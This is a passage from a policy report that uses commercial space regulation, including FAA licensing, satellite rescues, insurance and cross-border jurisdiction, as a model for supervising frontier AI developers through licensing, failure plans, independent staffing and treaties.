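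Only a licensed developer with security as good as the failed developer's should be allowed to buy the failed developer's model weights, and the supervisor should have to decide within a few weeks so that the sale doesn't collapse. The same rule has to apply to a lender that takes the weights as collateral, since otherwise a bank could end up owning a frontier model after a default. Creditors will object because the rule lowers the sale price, and developers will pay more to borrow as a result, but lenders will at least know the rule in advance.

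This control would matter even more under a treaty that copied the Liability Convention. A state would remain liable for a model after its sale, as a launching state does for a satellite, even if a foreign buyer caused the damage.

**Money for storage or deletion.** The developer should pay into a trust that its creditors can't reach. The sum need not be large. Twenty security staff at $500,000 a year each, plus $5 million a year for a secure site, would cost $30 million for two years. This is a rough guess, and running the model for customers would cost far more. Deletion would cost even less than storage, but it is harder to confirm than a satellite's descent, which radar can show. Nobody can prove that the last copy of a file is gone, so the supervisor would have to rely on access logs and sworn statements. It might prefer to keep one guarded copy in case investigators needed it.

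The supervisor should be able to appoint a manager who can give orders to the staff and promise them pay. Cloud companies and data centers should have to keep the security systems running for a month even if the developer has stopped paying, with the trust covering the bill. Otherwise, an unpaid provider could accidentally switch off the system guarding the weights.

### How banks do it

A law passed after the 2008 financial crisis requires large American banks to file plans for their own failure, known as living wills. Regulators sometimes reject these plans. In April 2016 they found the plans of five of the eight largest banks not credible and required those banks to revise them.

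Bank failures also show how quickly a supervisor may have to act. Customers of Silicon Valley Bank tried to withdraw $42 billion on March 9, 2023. Regulators closed the bank the next day, and a temporary government-run bank opened the following Monday. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) could act this fast because it had its own staff, a fund that banks pay into, and a long history of closing banks over a weekend. An AI supervisor would start with none of these. It would also find few suitable buyers for a failed developer, and the best qualified might be a market leader that competition officials did not want to see grow.

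### Could insurers price the risk?

Insurers can probably price some of the risk. They already sell policies against data theft and faulty software, and a developer's ordinary mistakes are fairly similar. A flaw in a widely used model is harder to insure than a rocket launch. Launch insurers have hundreds of flights to learn from, and the damage from one rocket mostly stays in one place, but a model's flaw could affect every customer on the same day, leaving no unaffected customers whose premiums could cover the losses. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that several large insurers had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI risks from some business policies.

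A supervisor also could not easily copy the maximum probable loss, because nobody can calculate which losses have a 1-in-10-million chance of happening with an AI model. A legislature could choose a figure instead. American nuclear plants must carry $500 million of private insurance per site, and if an accident costs more, the owners of all the reactors share the extra cost, up to a limit of more than $150 million per reactor. This works tolerably well with over 90 reactors, but with five frontier developers the pool would be small unless each one promised billions.

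Compulsory insurance would still be worth having, because an insurer with $500 million at stake will examine security closely. But insurers might refuse to offer cover. In the Iridium deal, Motorola could insist on removing the satellites if it couldn't buy insurance at a reasonable price and the government wouldn't provide the missing cover. Applying that rule to AI would let a few underwriters decide whether anyone could run a frontier model. They might be right to refuse, but they would base that decision on their own potential losses rather than the public's.

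### Would a rescue encourage recklessness?

A company that expects to be rescued can take more risks. This is a reasonable worry for AI because developers borrow heavily and governments use their products. In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government might backstop the financing of the company's chips, then quickly withdrew the suggestion.

The satellite rescues show that a government can save a system without saving its investors. Iridium's backers got almost nothing for their $5 billion, and OneWeb's creditors lost heavily. Few executives would take risks in the hope of such a rescue. An AI law could go further and require that, once the supervisor steps in, shareholders are paid last and managers lose their bonuses. The law should keep the weights secure and maintain service for customers for a short period, but it can let the company fail.

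Motorola, which had been Iridium's largest investor, was an exception. The government agreed to cover its liability for satellites it had built. That was probably worth it in 2000, because Motorola would otherwise have destroyed a network the military wanted. But a large investor in an AI developer could similarly refuse to pay for security or computing until the government accepted the risk. The supervisor would have much more bargaining power if the trust had already paid for both.

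## Can the supervisor stay competent and independent?

A supervisor that has to reject safety cases, halt models and take over failing developers needs people who understand the technology and the freedom to make decisions that AI companies oppose. The FAA's space office has struggled with both. It has fewer than 200 staff for an industry that flies more than 200 times a year, and one company does most of the flying.

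### Promoting launches and policing them

The 1984 law that gave the FAA's space office its job directed the Department of Transportation to "encourage, facilitate, and promote" private launches and to protect the public from them. The office still does both. In its budget request for fiscal year 2027, the FAA argues that more staff would maintain safety standards, cut delays and help the industry grow.

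This made some sense in 1984, when there was hardly an industry to regulate. The two tasks are compatible most of the time, since a rocket that killed bystanders would set every launch company back. They conflict when a company wants to launch before an FAA engineer's question has been resolved. Delaying the launch protects the public but holds back the industry, and only the delayed company complains.

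### More launches for each employee

Figures from GAO for 2015 to 2023, and from the FAA for later years, show how far launches and reentries have outgrown the office.

| Year | Launches and reentries | Staff | Operations per employee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2015 | 13 | 77 | 0.2 |
| 2019 | 31 | 96 | 0.3 |
| 2023 | 124 | 138 | 0.9 |
| 2025 | 205 | 160 | 1.3 |
| 2026 (forecast) | 225 | 146 | 1.5 |
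| 2027 (forecast and request) | 250 | 181 | 1.4 |

(The later rows use fiscal years and budgeted posts, so they don't match the earlier ones exactly.)

The office's budget fell from $42.0 million in 2025 to $39.6 million in 2026, which is a little over half the list price of one Falcon 9 launch. The administration has asked Congress for $56.8 million for 2027, including money for 70 new positions.

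The table overstates the problem somewhat, because one license can cover many flights and the fiftieth launch of a familiar rocket takes less work than the first. But the FAA must inspect every flight at least once, and GAO reported in 2024 that the FAA was doing lower-risk inspections remotely or from the company's own report afterward.

Money alone would not fix this. In eight of the nine years to 2023, the office employed fewer people than it was allowed to. It competes with launch companies for the same engineers, and two of its inspectors had recently left for private firms. When it advertised ten jobs in human spaceflight, four did not attract enough suitable candidates. A new employee can need two years of training to review applications for flights with people aboard. Providing that training leaves experienced staff less time for their own work.

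The office responded to the shortage by giving companies less help before they applied, which is the stage they complain about most. According to the Congressional Research Service, SpaceX vice president William Gerstenmaier told senators in 2023 that the office's funding should be doubled. SpaceX had a reason to want a bigger regulator because it could not fly a new vehicle until the office had reviewed its application. An AI developer that needed a license would have the same reason to want its supervisor well staffed, but one that only had to file reports would not, because it could keep working even if nobody read them.

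The FAA expects 10,000 licensed launches and reentries a year by 2035 (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Announces New Commercial Space Rules*). With the staff it wants for 2027, that would be 55 per employee. The forecast may well be too high, but even at a quarter of that number, the FAA could not keep inspecting launches and reentries as it does now.

### What SpaceX's dominance does to a threat

SpaceX conducts about five of every six American launches, including those for its own satellites. By mid-2025 it had made 494 licensed launches, while Rocket Lab, in second place, had made 64. The Congressional Research Service reports that Dan Murray, then a senior official in the space office, said SpaceX took up 80% of the staff's overtime, hundreds of hours a month.

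The government is also a customer with few alternatives. NASA has relied on SpaceX's Dragon to carry its astronauts since Boeing's Starliner capsule ran into trouble on its first crewed flight in 2024. The FAA has no authority over launches that the Defense Department contracts for, so a suspension would not legally stop them. But they depend on the same factories and engineers as licensed launches, and a long suspension would cut off much of the revenue that pays for both.

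SpaceX therefore has little reason to believe a threat of a long suspension. Only short suspensions, such as the grounding of Falcon 9 in July 2024, are credible threats. A short suspension can get a faulty part such as a valve replaced, but it is much less useful when the problem is a company's management habits, because those take longer to fix than the government can wait.

Officials also have their own careers to consider. In September 2024, after the FAA proposed fining SpaceX, Elon Musk called for the resignation of Mike Whitaker, the agency's head. Whitaker left on the day President Trump took office in January 2025, less than a year and a half into a five-year term. Agency heads often leave when the presidency changes hands, so his departure is poor evidence that the proposed fines led to it. Musk then spent several months advising the president on which federal employees to cut.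 Even without being threatened, an FAA lawyer could see that acting against SpaceX might put their job at risk.

### A ban on writing safety rules

Congress has forbidden the FAA to write most rules that protect people aboard commercial spacecraft. The ban, which the industry calls a learning period, dates from 2004 and was due to end in 2012. Congress has extended it several times, most recently in December 2024, when it moved the end date to January 1, 2028, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety*.

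Passengers instead fly under informed consent, after the company tells them that the flight is risky and that the government has not certified the vehicle. According to *Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety Regulations*, by the same service, the FAA can still restrict a design or practice that has caused a death or serious injury, or that contributed to an event with a high risk of one. It can also set rules for the crew, since a pilot who faints may endanger people on the ground.

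The argument for the ban, that early rules would have locked in designs nobody yet understood, was reasonable in 2004. But it depends on someone using the learning period to learn, and GAO found little sign of that. Before October 2023, the main standards committee had published only one new standard specifically for the safety of people aboard. The FAA did not know which voluntary standards companies were using, because it does not collect that information.

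The ban also makes it harder for the regulator to build expertise. FAA officials told GAO that they could not hire people for duties the law did not let them perform, and that uncertainty about the end date made it hard to prepare. In 2023 the agency estimated that a final rule would take about five years to write. If Congress lets the ban lapse in 2028, passengers could wait into the 2030s for the first proper rules.

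Some opponents of AI regulation have asked for a similar learning period. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. If a legislature does grant a learning period, it should fund a supervisor to collect incident data and train staff from the first day, so that a trained staff is in place when the ban ends.

### The 2025 order and the 2026 rule changes

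In August 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14335, *Enabling Competition in the Commercial Space Industry* (Federal Register, 2025). According to Mondaq's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on Enabling Competition*, the order aims to increase launches substantially by 2030 and directs officials to eliminate or speed up environmental reviews.

The order also affects who runs the regulator. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Enables Competition in the Commercial Space Industry* (2025) describes a new adviser on innovation and deregulation in the Transportation Department. It also states that the official in charge of the FAA's space office is to "drive regulatory reform", so the head of a safety regulator now has instructions to loosen its rules.

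A year later, on October 6, 2026, the U.S. Department of Transportation announced five proposed rule changes, described in its *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Five Actions*. The proposals would let companies apply electronically, submit three safety analyses as one, and skip an analysis where another approved method already covers the same requirement. Companies would also have more freedom to show that an unusual approach is equally safe.

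The three proposals that followed in November are more technical, and the public can comment on them until December 9. One would correct wording that applicants had misread. Another would let a company turn off its ability to abort a flight for one phase and turn it back on for a later one.

The third concerns vehicles that fall out of orbit on their own. Operators now have to calculate how many people the debris might hurt. Under the proposal, they could instead show that the vehicle would break up enough to rule out a single event that injures several people. According to Jspace News, the FAA reasons that such debris scatters over very large, mostly empty areas and that the overall limit on public risk would still apply. The FAA expects the change to save each applicant about 60 hours of engineering work, worth $5,777.

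The government argues that these proposals would remove paperwork without lowering safety. That is believable for most of them, though the savings are so small that they seem unlikely to speed up American spaceflight. The breakup proposal deserves more suspicion, because predictions of breakup have been wrong. NASA and SpaceX expected the trunk of the Dragon capsule, an unpressurized section that it discards before landing, to burn up completely during reentry, but in 2024 large pieces were found in Saskatchewan and North Carolina. The pieces hurt nobody and landed far apart, which fits the FAA's argument about scattering.

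Critics have a stronger example in a change the FAA made without public comment. The FAA keeps all aircraft out of the most dangerous airspace around a launch, but lets some fly through the outer parts of the hazard area. It used to cap these at 6,412 aircraft in any 12 months, which gave it 95% confidence that falling debris would not cause a fatal accident in 80 years. An FAA safety council removed the cap in a memo of June 8, 2026 (Head, 2026, *FAA will accept more risk to aircraft from space debris*).

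Those figures imply a risk of about 1 in 10 million per crossing:

- 6,412 crossings a year for 80 years is about 513,000 crossings.
- At 1 in 10 million each, that gives 0.05 expected accidents, or a 5% chance of at least one.
- With ten times as many crossings, equally risky, the expected number is 0.5 and the chance of at least one is about 40%.

The FAA's decision has some justification, since closing more airspace delays flights and can leave aircraft circling with little fuel. But the FAA could have raised the cap instead of removing it. With launches increasing and no limit in place, the total risk can rise without anyone deciding how much is acceptable. Head notes that the memo came four days before SpaceX sold shares to the public. The timing may be a coincidence, but the FAA would have trouble proving that because it also has a duty to promote the industry.

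The environmental proposal is also contested. Pawlyk's *FAA seeks to ease environmental reviews for commercial space launches* (2026) reports that the administration argued in July that red tape was holding the country back in a new space race. The next month, a campaign group filed a formal comment opposing weaker environmental reviews for launch sites (CSE, *FAA NPRM Waiver of Environmental Rules at Launch Sites*, 2026).

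### The AI testing bodies

The closest AI equivalents of the space office are CAISI in the US Commerce Department, Britain's AI Security Institute, and the European Commission's AI Office. Most of the figures below are from 2024 and 2025, and some have probably grown since.

| | CAISI | AI Security Institute | EU AI Office |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staff | Probably a few dozen | Over 100 technical staff | About 125, across all its work |
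| Money | $10 million from Congress in 2024 | £66 million a year | €46.5 million to start |
| Pay | Up to just under $200,000 | Up to about £145,000 | From about €4,000 a month for contract specialists |
| Can it demand a model? | No | No | Yes |

Anthropic has advertised research jobs at $315,000 to $560,000, before any shares. No government will match that. The British institute has done best at recruiting, by paying well above normal civil service rates and offering work that is hard to find elsewhere. Its chief scientist and chief technology officer had both worked at leading developers. Its budget is about twice that of the FAA's space office, which licenses an entire industry.

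But the British institute has no legal power to make a developer cooperate. Anthropic could decline its review in September 2026 without breaking any law. CAISI is in the same position, apart from any pressure the White House applies on its behalf. Testers who need a developer's permission have a reason to soften their findings. There is no good public evidence that either body has done so, and the British institute has repeatedly reported that it could break the safeguards of every system it tested. Still, neither body can require access to a model that a developer wants to withhold.

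The AI Office has the opposite problem. It can demand access and recommend large fines, but its 125 people also handle research funding, policy and help for European companies, so only some of them can examine a frontier model. The Commission can hire outside experts, but developers will often want the same people.

Few people are qualified to supervise frontier AI developers. The November 2026 Carnegie report by Ziosi and colleagues on California's AI law lists 18 writers and advisers. By the time it came out, six had changed employers, three of them to join developers or a state agency. The sample is tiny, and there is no sign that any of them behaved badly. But it suggests that a new supervisor will recruit from a group of people who mostly know one another and who have worked for the companies it supervises or soon could.

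All three bodies also have a version of the FAA's double task. CAISI belongs to a department that exists to help American business, and in 2025 its name changed from the AI Safety Institute to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The British institute's parent department seeks investment from AI companies, and the AI Office is supposed to promote European AI as well as regulate it.

### Governments as customers

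In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The next month OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their chatbots to federal agencies for $1. At that price the companies presumably wanted something besides revenue, such as a workforce that would find it hard to stop using the product.

The United States is less dependent on any one AI developer than on SpaceX. If a supervisor suspended one company's model, most agencies could move to a competitor's within weeks, though with some disruption. That makes a threat to suspend more believable in AI than in space. This advantage would shrink if one developer pulled well ahead, or if agencies built their systems around a single model. SpaceX also bought xAI in early 2026, so an AI supervisor might end up threatening the company that launches the government's astronauts.

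Being a customer can distort supervision in the other direction. The Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to drop its limits on the use of its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The dispute was over the terms of a sale, but if the same officials had controlled Anthropic's license, they could have used it to pressure the company into accepting their terms. An AI supervisor therefore needs as much independence from the government's buyers as from the developers.

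### Fees on licensees

Congress has begun charging launch companies a fee for each launch or reentry from 2026 on, based on payload weight up to a maximum. FLYING reports that the maximum starts at $30,000 and rises to $200,000 in 2033, when the rate will be $1.50 a pound. If companies paid the maximum for all 225 operations forecast for 2026, the total would be $6.75 million, about a sixth of the space office's budget, but most will pay much less. By 2033 the fees could cover a good part of the office's costs.

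Under the FAA's *Space Launch and Reentry Licensing and Permitting User Fees* (2026), the agency charges nothing until a launch has taken place, so it loses income when it grounds a rocket. The amounts are too small to matter yet, but the principle is bad, and an AI law should avoid it.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers nearly all of its budget from the companies it regulates, which shows that a serious safety agency can run on fees. But fees can also compromise a regulator's independence, as the Office of Thrift Supervision shows. Fees from the lenders it supervised funded this American bank regulator, and those lenders could choose a different regulator. Washington Mutual alone supplied more than a tenth of its income. The office was lenient with the bank, which collapsed in 2008, and Congress then abolished the office.

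With about five frontier developers, each would supply a larger share of the supervisor's fees than Washington Mutual did of its regulator's. The law should therefore set a yearly charge based on revenue or computing power, due whether or not the developer releases anything, and should prevent developers from choosing another supervisor. Fees would also help the supervisor pay its staff more, but only if the law exempted it from normal government salary limits.

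### Separating promotion from safety

The United States has tried several times to separate promoting an industry from regulating it. In 1974 Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had done both for nuclear power. In 1996, after a ValuJet crash in Florida killed 110 people, Congress removed the duty to promote air travel from the FAA's main safety mandate. The space office, however, kept its duty to promote launches.

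The aviation example is a reason not to expect too much from ending a regulator's duty to promote its industry. The FAA let Boeing's employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. By then the agency had been free of its duty to promote aviation for two decades. But it had too few experts, faced a powerful manufacturer and was under pressure not to delay an important product, and a new mandate doesn't change any of those conditions.

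Separating supervision from promotion is still worthwhile because it has few drawbacks and removes an excuse. Members of Congress have proposed moving the space office out of the FAA to report directly to the Transportation Secretary, which might bring it more money and attention. But the Congressional Research Service describes nothing in those plans that would end the office's duty to promote the industry. For AI, CAISI could keep its work on standards and business, while a separate agency issued licenses and ordered suspensions.

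### An accident board and cooling-off periods

Unlike a regulator, an accident board can independently judge whether the regulator was at fault. When Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo broke up in 2014, the NTSB faulted the company that built and tested it for failing to guard against a single pilot error. It also found that the FAA had approved the test flights despite gaps in the company's analysis of human error, and had later waived the requirement without the company asking. FAA staff had been under pressure to approve applications within 120 days. An operator-led investigation would have been unlikely to criticize the FAA this way, because the FAA would have had to accept its report.

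The NTSB can only make recommendations, so it has no licenses or other decisions of its own to defend. An AI board could be equally small. It would need the power to take logs and question staff, and its investigators could work on other kinds of computer failure between AI incidents. Of the four remedies, this one has the best record relative to its cost.

The evidence on officials moving to private jobs is mixed. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann, 2018) found, as critics fear, that American patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. But *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi, 2014) found that more bank regulators moved to private jobs when enforcement was strict. One explanation is that tough rules make people who understand them more valuable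 to employers, which would give ambitious officials a reason to be strict.

A cooling-off period makes officials wait before they join a company they supervised. Senior American bank examiners must wait a year after leaving their jobs before they can work for a bank they examined. No such rule stopped Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, from joining Anthropic in 2025. There was little reason to stop her, since the institute had no power to punish anyone. A cooling-off period would matter much more at a licensing agency.

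In a field this small, a long ban on working for developers after leaving the agency would hurt recruitment. A 30-year-old engineer may never join if leaving means giving up two years of a developer's salary. A one-year ban is probably about right for staff who decide on licenses or suspensions, with the agency paying their salary during that year, and a shorter ban for staff who only run tests. Recruits from developers should have to sell their shares before they start, because rules about future jobs don't address conflicts of interest that exist from the first day, such as an inspector owning half a million dollars of OpenAI stock.

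## Does national supervision hold when developers can cross borders?

Even a well-staffed, independent supervisor can act only on companies subject to its country's law. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty requires "the appropriate State Party to the Treaty" to authorize and supervise private space companies, but the treaty does not define "appropriate". This gap has caused space companies little trouble for decades. AI developers can move their work abroad more easily, so a treaty on AI would need a clearer rule for which country supervises them.

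### The appropriate state

The singular "State" suggests that the drafters expected each activity to have one obvious supervisor. Today a company can register in one country, launch from a second and control its satellites from a third, and all three could reasonably claim to be the appropriate state.

*Implications of State Authorization and Continuous Supervision for Contemporary Space Activities* (Takeuchi, 2020) compares how Japan, the United States and France decide whom to license. Japan licenses launches and satellite control conducted from its territory. The United States and France also license their own companies abroad. American law covers some foreign companies that Americans control, and French law covers French firms that buy a launch or operate a satellite anywhere.

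These rules can overlap. An American company that flew its own rocket from French Guiana and controlled the satellites from Japan would need permission from the American, French and Japanese governments. The rules can also leave gaps. Going by Takeuchi's account, a Japanese company that launched from India and controlled its satellite from Kenya would not need a Japanese license. If Kenya had no law on satellite control, nobody would be supervising the satellite in orbit, although Japan would arguably still be responsible for it under Article VI.

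### Do operators shop for lenient rules?

Takeuchi warns that differences between national rules could lead to "license shopping", in which companies move to whichever country asks least of them.

Varda, the startup whose drug capsule was stranded in orbit for months, looks at first like an example. After the FAA and the Air Force turned it down in 2023, it arranged to land later capsules at the Koonibba Test Range in South Australia. The first landed in February 2025 and the second in May. The Australian Space Agency called the February landing the first commercial return authorized under the country's 2018 space law.

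But Varda remained under its American regulator. Quartz pointed out that an American company landing in Australia needs permission from both countries, so the move gave Varda an extra supervisor. Quartz also noted that the Australian range and the air above it are less busy than the Utah site, which could make a landing easier to arrange. According to Austrade's *Space manufacturer picks Australia for payload returns* (2025), Australian officials had approached the company. Austrade's job is to attract foreign business, so it has an interest in telling that story, but nothing public contradicts it. Varda seems to have been looking for an available landing site more than for a lenient license.

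Swarm is a better example of a company going around its regulator, since it launched from India after the FCC refused permission. The FCC could still penalize it, because Swarm was an American company that needed American radio licenses to do business.

The evidence that companies shop among countries is stronger where they need mostly paperwork from a government. Satellite operators need a government to file for radio frequencies and orbital positions on their behalf. In the late 1980s Tonga claimed 16 positions above the equator, far more than it could use, and later rented some out. In 2021 Rwanda filed for more than 327,000 satellites in plans linked to an American entrepreneur's company.

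Physical operations have moved much less. Most of the world's commercial launches take place in the United States, which has some of the most demanding rules. Takeuchi observes that American debris standards go beyond the international guidelines despite the possible economic cost. Launch companies stay for government contracts, investors and engineers, and export controls make it hard to take a rocket design abroad. The space record therefore gives little support to the fear that strict safety rules drive operators away. This is only partly reassuring for AI, because model files are much easier to move than rocket factories.

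### Common standards at the UN and in Europe

The UN General Assembly's *Recommendations on national legislation relevant to the peaceful exploration and use of outer space* (2013) address which state is the "appropriate state" to supervise a space activity. Under them, a state should supervise space activities on its own territory and those of its citizens and companies elsewhere. If another state is already exercising jurisdiction, the first should consider dropping duplicate requirements. States should also continue supervision when a satellite changes hands in orbit.

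This scheme is sensible, but each state might stand aside because it believes the other is in charge, so a binding version should require written confirmation before either does so. The UN General Assembly adopted the recommendations without a vote, but their preamble says they are not an authoritative interpretation of the space treaties.

Takeuchi found that states had mostly copied the form of the recommendations, with a licensing system and penalties, but differed on what an operator must do to get a license. For example, under the American guidance in that comparison, a satellite's disposal should have at least a 90% chance of success, a figure that does not appear in the UN's debris guidelines.

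The European Union is trying to settle those conditions for its members. The European Commission proposed an EU Space Act in June 2025, with common rules on safety, cybersecurity and environmental effects. The Council of the European Union's progress report from May, *Regulation on the safety, resilience and sustainability of space activities* (2026), describes how national governments have since revised the text.

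Under the revised text, the country where a launch takes place would certify it, rather than the country where the company is established. This makes it harder for companies to shop for looser rules, since a launch site is harder to move than a registered address. Only the certifying country could add stricter rules, and only if they were objectively necessary. Operators from outside the EU would have to register before selling space services there, with a separate route for those from countries whose rules the EU accepts as equivalent.

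In November 2026 the European Parliament's industry committee backed its own version of the EU Space Act by 72 votes to one, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs back EU ‘Space Act’ as orbital congestion doubles in three years* (2026). It would limit each equivalence decision to four years, with a possible one-year renewal, and would grant equivalence only to countries that open their markets to European operators. The market-access condition has little to do with safety, so a country with excellent rules could fail it because of a trade dispute.

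The Act is not yet law. The committee also voted to open negotiations with the national governments, so the space commissioner's hope of a deal in the second half of 2026, which Agence Europe reported in May, now looks optimistic. Governments have rightly asked how the Act would affect their liability under the space treaties. If Sweden certified an Italian company's launch, Italy might still have to answer for a decision made by Swedish officials.

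### Which state would answer for an AI developer?

Suppose a developer has its headquarters in the United States and trains a model in Malaysia. An employee in London gives the model's agents internet access, and they damage a bank in Chile. A treaty could make any of four states the appropriate one:

- *The headquarters state* can reach the company's managers, records and money. But a headquarters can be little more than an address, and ownership complicates things. Google DeepMind is based in London and has an American parent.
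- *The data center state* can send inspectors to the building and cut off the electricity. It may know nothing about the model, though, especially if the developer has rented the chips for a few months.
- *The staff's state* can question the person who made the mistake. A single experiment may involve people in several countries, so this test would often give several answers.
- *The users' state* has the best reason to care about harm to its people. If every such state were a supervisor, a popular model would have nearly 200 of them.

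The headquarters state is the best choice to lead supervision if the treaty defines headquarters as the place where senior managers actually run the company. Some tax laws use a similar test for companies that exist abroad only on paper. The test would have to cover parent companies too.

The state hosting the data center should have the narrower duty of refusing large training runs by any developer without a license from a treaty member. It should also be able to stop a dangerous run in an emergency. Without a lead supervisor, the United States might order the developer to preserve the Malaysian copy as evidence while Malaysia ordered its deletion.

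Developers already divide their work across borders. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in Southeast Asia to use Nvidia chips they could not buy in China. Companies can also move their headquarters. Manus, an AI agent company founded in China, moved to Singapore in 2025, and Meta agreed to buy it that December. China's Commerce Ministry soon announced a review of whether the deal complied with its export rules, so China still claimed some authority over the deal after the company had left. Access to chips or American money explains these moves at least as well as a wish for softer safety rules.

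### Models are easier to move than rockets

Copying a two-terabyte model to another country takes less than half an hour over a connection of 10 gigabits a second. The copy works as well as the original, which stays in the first country. If a supervisor in one country suspended the model, staff in the other could keep running it unless the order covered every copy and someone enforced it there.

With *open-weight models*, the developer does not even need to move. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (November 2026), the Republican chairs of two House committees found that American companies were adopting Chinese models because the models are cheap, work well and are easy to customize. Their examples were Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor.

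This use has no obvious supervisor. China's approval rules do not cover a service offered only to Americans. California does not treat an American company that only runs a downloaded model as a frontier developer, because the company hasn't trained anything. The Chinese developer may have no American office.

The two chairs want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. That is practical because the government knows its contractors, but it would not stop a criminal or a startup with no federal business from using them. To reach other users, the American government could regulate the cloud companies that run these models at scale, for instance by making them report serious incidents. This would supervise how the models are used in the United States but give the government no say over what the Chinese developer publishes next.

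### What still ties a developer down

Training the largest models is much harder to hide than copying them. A training run at California's threshold would take 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips about a month, and the chips would draw about as much electricity as 100,000 American homes. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) quotes earlier researchers' description of computing power as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". A government can find a large data center, keep chips out of it, and estimate how much training it could do.

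Chips are the strongest of these ties. Nvidia designs most of the best ones, a Taiwanese company manufactures them, and a Dutch company makes machines that the manufacturer needs. The governments involved could block chip sales to a country that sheltered unlicensed developers. But this threat would weaken as China made more of its own chips. It also does little about models that already exist, because a few dozen of Nvidia's H100 chips can run a model with a trillion weights.

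Governments also have leverage over foreign developers that want to operate in their markets. The EU's AI Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it trained the model, and requires most foreign developers to appoint a representative there. When Italy's privacy regulator blocked ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI changed its disclosures and user controls, and the service returned within about a month.

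Governments have used control over market access to regulate shipping for decades. Nearly half of the world's shipping capacity sails under the flags of Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands, mostly for foreign owners. Since 1982, European authorities have responded by inspecting visiting ships themselves and detaining the dangerous ones. An AI developer, however, can withhold a model from a market, as Meta did in 2024 when it kept its new multimodal models out of the EU, citing unpredictable regulation. Control over market access also gives a government no power over a model that its developer uses only internally.

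### Certifying the regulators

Robert Trager and colleagues proposed in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023) that an international organization certify countries instead of companies. Each country would have to adopt the organization's minimum standards and enforce them on its developers, and the organization would check whether it did.

Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified countries, and could stop exporting AI chips to them. Countries would therefore have a commercial reason to supervise their developers, even if they did not think AI was dangerous.

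Aviation shows that limiting market access can push other countries to supervise their companies better. In May 2021 the FAA downgraded its rating of Mexico's aviation regulator for failing to meet international standards. Mexican airlines could not add new routes to the United States until the FAA restored the rating in September 2023. The FAA did not have to inspect each airline, and the airlines had a reason to want a better regulator at home.

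The chip ban seems easier to enforce than the import ban. Customs officers can identify a shipment of chips, but they can't tell whether the designer of a washing machine used an uncertified model. A bigger problem is that the system depends on countries like the United States to punish outsiders. Few members would stop trading with the United States if the organization refused to certify it.

### Treaties that can stop a training run

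Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional AI safety treaty. Developers that train models with more than a set amount of computation would have to undergo audits of their models, security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risk was unacceptable.

This is closer to continuing supervision than anything the G20 has discussed, and it would be a large change for the British and American institutes, which still need a developer's consent to test a model. The threshold is also unsettled, as Scholefield and colleagues found proposals for international agreements ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a 10,000-fold range. They also quote the British institute's warning that its tests could not certify a system as safe, so officials would have to decide on incomplete evidence whether to order a pause.

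A treaty binds only the states that join it. A developer facing a pause could continue its work in a country outside the treaty if that country had enough chips, so members would also need to control chip exports.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would treat outsiders much more harshly. It is meant to prevent superintelligence rather than supervise its developers. Members would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. They would also move any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into declared sites that international inspectors could visit.

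The draft would cut off non-members' access to AI chips. Members would have to assist, or at least not impede, "reasonable measures" to prevent dangerous AI development in non-member countries. Countries might disagree about whether those measures included sabotage or military force, and a mistaken judgment could start a war. The draft deals with outsiders more fully than the other proposals do, but few governments would accept these obligations and risks unless they already believed that superintelligence would kill everyone.

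### The Manchester Compact

In September 2026 Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, said he would use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to broker a global agreement on AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, describes him presenting Britain as an honest broker. On November 30 Burnham gave the plan a name, the Manchester Compact, and four aims, which the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out:

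- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The third aim comes closest to supervision, but there is no treaty text yet, and nothing in the announcement would require a state to license its developers or take responsibility for them. Burnham also did not propose any penalty for countries that don't join. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Burnham has also offered the institute's expertise to other countries, which could help governments that have no testers of their own.

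Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law at home. By waiting, the government avoids writing British rules that an international deal might soon replace. But it will also be asking other countries to guarantee independent checks while a developer can still lawfully refuse one in London, as Anthropic did in September.

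Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can lead on AI safety but needs the support of the United States and China. The United States will be hard to persuade. By the 2025 G20 summit, it had rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control" of AI, Deccan Herald reported. The G20's *AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), which came out of a September meeting in North Carolina while the United States held the group's presidency, is mainly about productivity and industrial growth.

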